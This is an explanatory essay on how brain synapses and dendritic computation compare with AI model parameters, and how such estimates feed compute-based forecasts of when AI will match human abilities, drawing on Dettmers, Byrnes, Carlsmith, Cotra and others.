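Kurzweil had treated the number of synapses as a target for machines to reach, but Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who popularised backpropagation, saw signs that machines need fewer connections. In 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 seemed to know hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that the models might therefore have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

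Mistral AI gives about 1.05 trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4 (October 2026), with about 49 billion active at a time. The brain's estimated 10¹⁴ synapses are still about 95 times the total and about 2,000 times the active number. The first ratio is more suitable for comparing storage, because an inactive parameter still holds something the model has learned. The second is closer to a comparison of computation, but it leaves out how often each synapse or parameter is used.

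Even as a comparison of storage, the ratio of 95 is rough. One weight can represent all the synapses between two neurons. If connected neurons shared five synapses on average, 10¹⁴ synapses would correspond to 2 × 10¹³ connections, and the ratio would fall to 19. A synapse and a parameter may also store different amounts of information. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and their colleagues measured synapses in a piece of rat hippocampus and estimated that the size of a synapse can store about 4.7 bits. At that rate, 10¹⁴ synapses could store about 59 terabytes. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 2.1 terabytes, so the ratio would be about 28.

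The ratio also doesn't measure how much a brain or a model knows. Many synapses help control movement or process the senses, and a model trained mainly on text can do without much of that. Trained networks may also differ in how well they use their capacity. Hinton's argument depends on this difference between capacity and knowledge, but it compares a person with a model trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model's wider knowledge could come from the extra text rather than a better algorithm.

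Parameter counts are an even poorer guide to speed. A model with 49 billion active parameters performs roughly 100 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The number of operations per second depends on how many tokens the computer processes in that time. Unlike a synapse, which serves only the two cells it connects, a parameter can be used on thousands of texts at once, because a network shares its weights across tokens.

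Synapse counts come from anatomy and do not depend on any theory of the neuron, but describing each synapse by a single number, its strength, assumes the point-neuron model. In a cell with active dendrites, the synapse's location matters too. If a neuron has 50 branches that work separately, specifying which one a synapse is on takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, slightly more than Bartol and colleagues' estimate for its strength. A brain could use those extra bits as memory only if learning can determine which branch a synapse ends up on.

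## Whether active dendrites should change the estimates used in AI forecasting

Estimates that multiply the numbers of neurons, synapses and signals leave out any computation a neuron does after signals arrive. If dendrites do much of this computation, matching the brain takes more computing power than estimated, and forecasts based on when computers will match it should give a later date. Forecasters and their critics disagree about whether this correction is large, small or irrelevant.

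### Dettmers's figure of 10²¹

In his 2015 blog post *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil's estimate relied on outdated neuroscience. He thought the discovery that dendrites process information was enough to raise the brain's estimated complexity by several orders of magnitude.

He compared a single neuron to a convolutional network. Signals from the synapses pass through a filter that covers the dendritic branches and the last few moments, much as an image filter covers neighbouring pixels. A dendritic spike then works like max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring signals.

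Dettmers's total for the whole brain is 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, writes out the product behind it:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5)

| Factor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | Neurons in the brain |
| 200 | Times per second that each neuron fires |
| 10,000 × 5 | Synapses per neuron, each over five time steps |
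| 5 × 50 × 5 | Five branches on each of 50 dendrites, over five time steps |

The five time steps come from psychology. People need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of video at 30 frames per second, and Dettmers chose five. The last factor, 1,250, represents the dendrites, and without it the product would be 8.6 × 10¹⁷.

Dettmers called his total a lower bound because it leaves out protein signalling, changes in gene activity, the detailed shape of the dendritic tree and much else. He also rejected the idea that engineers could get by with less computation than the brain uses. He expected evolution to have optimised brains thoroughly because they use a lot of energy, and he thought it "rather arrogant" to promise better algorithms than those of a brain that nobody understands.

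To estimate when a computer would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s, he started from the fastest supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2. It achieved 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the HPCG benchmark, which he preferred to the usual one because it also tests how quickly a machine moves data. Reaching 10²¹ would take 21 doublings, which would happen by 2053 at 1.8 years per doubling, the average over the previous 60 years, or by 2078 at three years per doubling. He also gave a date of 2037 for growth at the pace of Moore's law, but that requires a doubling about every 12 or 13 months, faster than the law is usually taken to imply. He considered dates after 2080 more realistic and concluded that a technological singularity, the point at which machines surpass people and progress accelerates uncontrollably, was unlikely this century.

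### Why the product is too large

Byrnes objects mainly to multiplying the number of synapses by the number of branches. For a neuron with 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, the product is 2.5 million, but each synapse is on only one branch. A program could first calculate what each synapse contributes to its own branch, then combine the branches. The amount of computation would then depend on the sum of the two numbers, 10,250, instead of their product, which is about 244 times larger.

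Byrnes also disagrees with how Dettmers treats time. Dettmers combines each of five moments at the synapse with each of five moments at the branch, which gives 25 operations. Byrnes would keep a few running values for the neuron and update them at each step, as an integrate-and-fire model does with its voltage. Finally, most synapses are silent at any given moment, which reduces the count by roughly another factor of ten. With these changes, he gets a figure about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's. He asks readers not to treat it as his own estimate of what the brain needs, because he meant only to show that 10²¹ was unjustified. In a note added in December 2025, he withdrew some details of the post but said he was more confident than ever in this part.

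Dettmers's own figures for one cell type support the objection. He gives the brain 100 million Purkinje cells, each with 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, and suggests a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5. The same formula then gives

10⁸ × 200 × (100,000 × 5) × (10 × 1,000 × 5) = 5 × 10²⁰

So about 0.1% of the brain's neurons would account for nearly half of his total. Yet he also writes that Purkinje cells add up their inputs linearly. If they do, a modeller can account for each synapse's position in its weights and drop the last bracket, which lowers the figure for these cells to 10¹⁶. Purkinje dendrites can produce calcium spikes, so a purely linear model probably leaves something out, but this doesn't justify multiplying every synapse by every branch.

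### How Dettmers's forecast has held up

Supercomputers have improved at about the pace Dettmers expected. In June 2025, El Capitan, a US government machine, had the best HPCG result, about 17.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is 30 times Tianhe-2's result, so performance has doubled about every two years since his post. At that pace, a single supercomputer would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s in the late 2050s.

AI companies have grown their computing power much faster, by connecting large numbers of chips that do less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so a million of them would have a theoretical peak of about 10²¹. In December 2024 xAI announced plans for a cluster of about that size. A cluster's real speed is well below its peak because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Even so, Dettmers did not expect so much computing power so early.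 In a later comment that readers of Byrnes's post discuss, he predicted that physical limits would allow only about a hundredfold further improvement. According to Byrnes, Dettmers had by then come to believe that ordinary computers could never achieve human-level general intelligence.

AI systems have also become useful with far less than 10²¹ FLOP/s. A language model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, a hundred-millionth of Dettmers's figure. Such a model can write software and hold a conversation, neither of which computers could do well in 2015. Machines can therefore take over a good deal of intellectual work long before they reach Dettmers's threshold. But 10¹³ FLOP/s may not be enough to match a brain, since such a model can't do everything a person can.

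### Carlsmith's range, and the room it leaves for dendrites

Carlsmith reached much lower figures in his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Using what he calls the mechanistic method, he estimates how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks, which doesn't require reproducing every voltage.

Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so synapses receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals per second. He allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One operation is enough to add a weight to a total, and 100 would allow for more complicated synaptic behaviour.

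He separately estimates the computation needed for firing decisions. With 10¹¹ neurons and between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure per neuron is close to what a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron requires, which Eugene Izhikevich put at 1,200 operations per millisecond (1.2 million per second) in a 2004 comparison of neuron models.

Dendrites could fit within this range or exceed it, depending on how much a branch does. Suppose that each of the roughly 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum has 50 branches, and that each branch needs as much computation as an integrate-and-fire neuron, about 5,000 FLOP/s. The branches would then require

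1.7 × 10¹⁰ × 50 × 5,000 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

This is several times Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ but well below the top of his range. If each branch instead needed a full Hodgkin–Huxley model, the total would be about 10¹⁸, ten times the top of the range. Whether dendritic spikes should change the estimate therefore depends on whether a simple rule, such as a threshold for each branch, captures what they contribute to the task.

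Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He finds arguments for figures above and below his range, and thinks those for lower figures are stronger. He also points out that it is easier to show that a certain amount of computation is enough than to show that less would not be.

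Another of his methods compares parts of the brain, such as the visual cortex, with artificial systems that do similar work. He takes the result as weak evidence that his range is not much too low. Estimates based on deep networks trained to imitate neurons in the retina are higher, but he gives them even less weight.

Another method uses the brain's energy supply to limit estimates of its computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, including any erased in its dendrites. If it performed the 10²¹ operations per second that Dettmers estimates, it could erase only about six bits per operation, even if it wasted no energy. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the computation needed to match the brain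 is unlikely to exceed the limit it suggests.

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. They included Athanasia Papoutsi, who had helped to model the human dendrites that may compute exclusive-or, and Blake Richards, who had worked on learning in neurons with separate compartments. Some were sympathetic to his range and others more sceptical. He warns that the people he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates, and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

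### The falling leaf

Dettmers and Carlsmith both start from the brain's mechanisms. Other people doubt that the computation needed to simulate a neuron is much of a guide to what an AI needs. They had a chance to make that case in September 2021, when Michael St Jules shared a study by Beniaguev and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* (St Jules, 2021). Beniaguev's group had needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a simulated pyramidal cell. St Jules took this to mean that people might be underestimating animal brains by a factor of up to about 1,000 relative to artificial networks.

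Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, pointed out two gaps in that argument. First, the study did not test how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial network. Two very different systems may each be bad at imitating the other, so the factor of 1,000 may partly reflect that mismatch. He thought this alone could easily account for a factor of ten. Second, the study covered only one cell. An artificial network that imitates many neurons together might need far fewer units per neuron, and the factor of 1,000 could even shrink towards one.

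Steven Byrnes, who had replied to Dettmers earlier that year, compared the neuron to a transistor. In a chip, a transistor only needs to be on or off, but describing a real one takes three equations with 22 parameters even to a first approximation. Byrnes expected most of a neuron's complexity to be equally irrelevant to human intelligence. He thought microscopic worms might be different, because an animal with so few neurons may have to use every quirk of each one.

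Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, asked what it means for a biological neuron to be more powerful than an artificial one. If it means only that the neuron is harder to simulate, he wrote, then a leaf falling from a tree is more powerful than his laptop. Predicting exactly where a leaf will land takes an enormous calculation, but for most purposes we only need to know that it will land somewhere below the branch. Likewise, a network of simple units might learn to do the brain's tasks without reproducing the behaviour of any particular neuron.

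St Jules replied that a neuron, unlike a leaf, can compute many functions of its inputs, depending on its synapses. He suspected that it has more *useful* adjustable properties than an artificial unit with the same number of inputs. Kokotajlo accepted this as a sensible definition, and both agreed that the study was weak evidence for it. If a single artificial unit could have imitated the cell, they could have ruled out the highest estimates of the brain's power. But Kokotajlo had expected a neuron to be hard to imitate, so the result barely changed his mind. St Jules eventually lowered his guess from 1,000 to 10.

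Kokotajlo also estimated the effect on forecasts, but made an arithmetic mistake that nobody in the thread corrected. He guessed that the imitating network had 100,000 parameters and used each one every millisecond, or 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron. He multiplied this by 10¹¹ neurons and got 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹⁹. He concluded that the study would raise the usual estimate by a factor of ten at most, but his assumptions imply a factor of 1,000.

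Even 10¹⁹ is probably too low for a network of this kind. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* describes the network as having seven layers of 128 units. With one weight per connection, the six sets of connections between those layers contain 98,304 weights, almost exactly Kokotajlo's guess. But the network also has separate weights for different moments in time, and its first layer needs weights for all of the cell's synapses. Ten million weights would bring the total to 10²¹, Dettmers's figure.

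The falling-leaf objection still holds, because it doesn't depend on how large the number is. It would fail if AI systems had to copy the brain's neurons closely to do its tasks, but so far they have done many of those tasks with simple units. The simulated pyramidal cell that researchers later trained on images and parity looks more like St Jules's small computer than a leaf. But a few threshold units can also compute parity, so reproducing a cell's useful work may take far less computation than reproducing its full behaviour.

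Dettmers's critics made the same distinction. A reader of his blog objected that you can't infer a processor's speed from the computation needed to model a transistor. Dettmers called the point "quite right" but added that a brain may have to do a lot of seemingly useless processing to find the useful results. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post suggested that Dettmers's analysis would be much more reasonable as an estimate for whole brain emulation. A copy of a particular brain might well have to preserve the details of each neuron.

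Dettmers had also anticipated a comparison with aircraft, which he associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Bird flight is extremely complicated, but an aeroplane needs only a wing of the right shape. Dettmers agreed that engineers needn't copy every biological detail, and asked which ones they should copy. His question is fair, but engineers can answer it by building systems and testing them, without first deciding what a dendrite does.

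### From the brain's speed to the size of a model

Kokotajlo was trying to correct an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Cotra tried to predict when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Earlier forecasters had mostly tried to predict when a computer could *run* something like a brain, but training takes much more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

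In the part of her report that relies most directly on the brain's speed, Cotra proceeds roughly as follows.

1. She takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the middle estimate for the brain, drawing on Carlsmith's work.
2. She raises it to 10¹⁶, because she expects artificial designs to be less efficient than evolved ones.
3. She converts this speed into a number of parameters by assuming that the model will do about as much computation per parameter as existing networks do.
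4. She estimates how much training data a model of that size needs, and how long the model has to act before it finds out how well it did.
5. She multiplies these quantities to get the total training computation, and works out when falling prices, better algorithms and larger budgets will make it affordable.

For example, if a model performs two operations with each parameter ten times a second, then 10¹⁶ FLOP/s corresponds to 5 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The brain has a similar number of synapses, but Cotra doesn't assume that one synapse equals one parameter. She estimates model size from how much computation the brain does, so a large correction for dendrites would raise her estimate.

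She also considered other anchors, including the computation a person's brain performs while growing up and the computation in all of animal evolution. Her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she changed it to about 2040, and none of the main reasons she gave concerned the biology of neurons. For instance, she had come to think that AI could transform the world by automating research, and that training it might not require such long tasks.

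AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected forecasts based on the brain's computation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a brain and an AI will use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody should predict when AI will arrive by asking when computers will use the same amount of power. On this view, it makes no difference whether the estimate for the brain includes dendrites.

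Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report more to bound the date than to pinpoint it. He argued that if people can afford to train a model as large as the brain on a very generous amount of data, and researchers keep improving their methods, it would be surprising if AI took much longer. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on assumptions unrelated to neurons.

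One of those assumptions has already mattered more than most proposed corrections for dendrites. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed 16 times, and halving every eight months reduces it about 33,000 times. The second reduction is about 2,000 times as large as the first, and that is twice St Jules's original factor for the neuron.

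### How many years a correction is worth

St Jules's two guesses, 10 and 1,000, give a convenient way to test how much dendrites matter to a forecast. Applied to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, they raise the requirement to 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If available computation doubles every T years, the delay is

delay = T × log₂(correction)

A tenfold correction takes 3.3 doublings and a thousandfold correction takes about 10. Training a larger model delays the date further because it also needs more data. In Cotra's framework, the data grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so total training computation grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.8. A model ten times larger needs about 63 times as much training computation, and one a thousand times larger needs about 250,000 times as much.

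The table uses two of Dettmers's growth rates and a third from Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI. In 2024 they found that the computation used to train leading AI models had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. The table uses a factor of four, which means a doubling every six months.

| Growth in computation | Delay in running the model, ×10 | Delay in running it, ×1,000 | Delay in training it, ×10 | Delay in training it, ×1,000 |
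|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | 18 years | 54 years |
| Doubling every 1.8 years | 6 years | 18 years | 11 years | 32 years |
| Fourfold every year | 1.7 years | 5 years | 3 years | 9 years |

A thousandfold correction could therefore delay a forecast by five years or by more than fifty. Dettmers's forecast was pessimistic because it combined a high requirement with slow growth. The fast rate in the bottom row depends partly on companies spending more every year. They can't do that indefinitely, so a large correction could cause a longer delay than that row shows.

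These delays apply only if the forecast depends on matching the brain. If a much smaller model can do the work, or if nobody knows how to train the larger one, changing the estimate for a neuron doesn't change the date by the amounts in the table.

### What forecasters use instead

By 2026, forecasters could measure AI systems directly, and some of the most prominent relied mainly on those measurements. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies.

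Task length means how long a skilled person would take to do the same work. Researchers give an AI system tasks of different lengths and find the length at which it succeeds at a set rate, such as half or 80% of the time. They then extrapolate the trend in that length. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the tasks become ten times longer in 13 to 15 months. The calculation doesn't involve neurons, so its result would be the same even if the brain's computing power turned out to be 1,000 times higher than Carlsmith's estimate.

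The measurements also have weaknesses. Forecasters still have to decide how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace, say, a researcher, and success on tidy test problems may not carry over to ordinary work. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it also depends on prices and competition. But these measures track what AI systems can do, while a brain estimate gives at best the computing power that should be enough.

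Dendrites could still affect such forecasts indirectly. If some human abilities depended on computation that simple units can reproduce only with enormous computing resources, progress on tasks that need those abilities should slow as AI approaches them. Forecasters would then see the slowdown in the trend, even if they didn't know its cause.

### How far the old model of the neuron shaped the estimates

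Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021), which St Jules linked alongside the study, describes the units of artificial networks as modelled on what neuroscientists knew about neurons in the 1950s. This suggests that the units are simple because people knew too little about neurons, which is only partly true. McCulloch and Pitts left out complications they knew about, and engineers later had practical reasons to keep the units simple.

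In Quanta Magazine (2025), the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls McCulloch and Pitts's framework "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired that way. That is a harsh but largely fair description of the 1943 nets as biology. His criticism would undermine a forecast that counts each neuron as one switch, but not one based on measurements of what AI systems can do.

Some comparisons do equate neurons with artificial units without much thought. *Benchmarking the Singularity* (2019), a message to the Extropians mailing list, gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo between 10,752 and 21,504 "neurons" and between 56 million and 226 million "synapses", then compares these totals with the human brain's. The lower neuron count is 42 layers times 256 units. But AlphaGo is a convolutional network that applies each of its filters at all 361 points of the Go board, and counting a separate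 unit at every point would raise the lower figure to about 3.9 million. The synapse counts match a network in which every unit connects to every unit in all the other layers, but convolutional networks are not built that way. Equating neurons with units therefore makes the artificial network hard to count too, apart from any question about dendrites.

Artificial networks influenced Dettmers's high estimate as much as Kurzweil's lower one, which relies on the weighted sum. The influence is less obvious in Dettmers's case because he wanted to replace the simple neuron. His formula keeps the standard product of neurons, synapses and firing rate, including the 200 signals per second that he attributes to Kurzweil, and adds a factor for dendrites. To calculate that factor, he used the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model, in which a neuron filters its inputs, passes the result through a nonlinear function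 and fires at random at the resulting rate. He writes that he chose this model mainly because it is "very close to deep learning", so his estimate reflects the convolutional networks of 2015.

Carlsmith relied less on any single model of the neuron. The bottom of his range corresponds to a weighted sum, but he also considered models that require more computation and gave probabilities instead of one figure. Cotra adopted that uncertainty and added her own about training. In both reports, the main idea that remains from the point neuron is that a few operations per signal are a sensible starting point.
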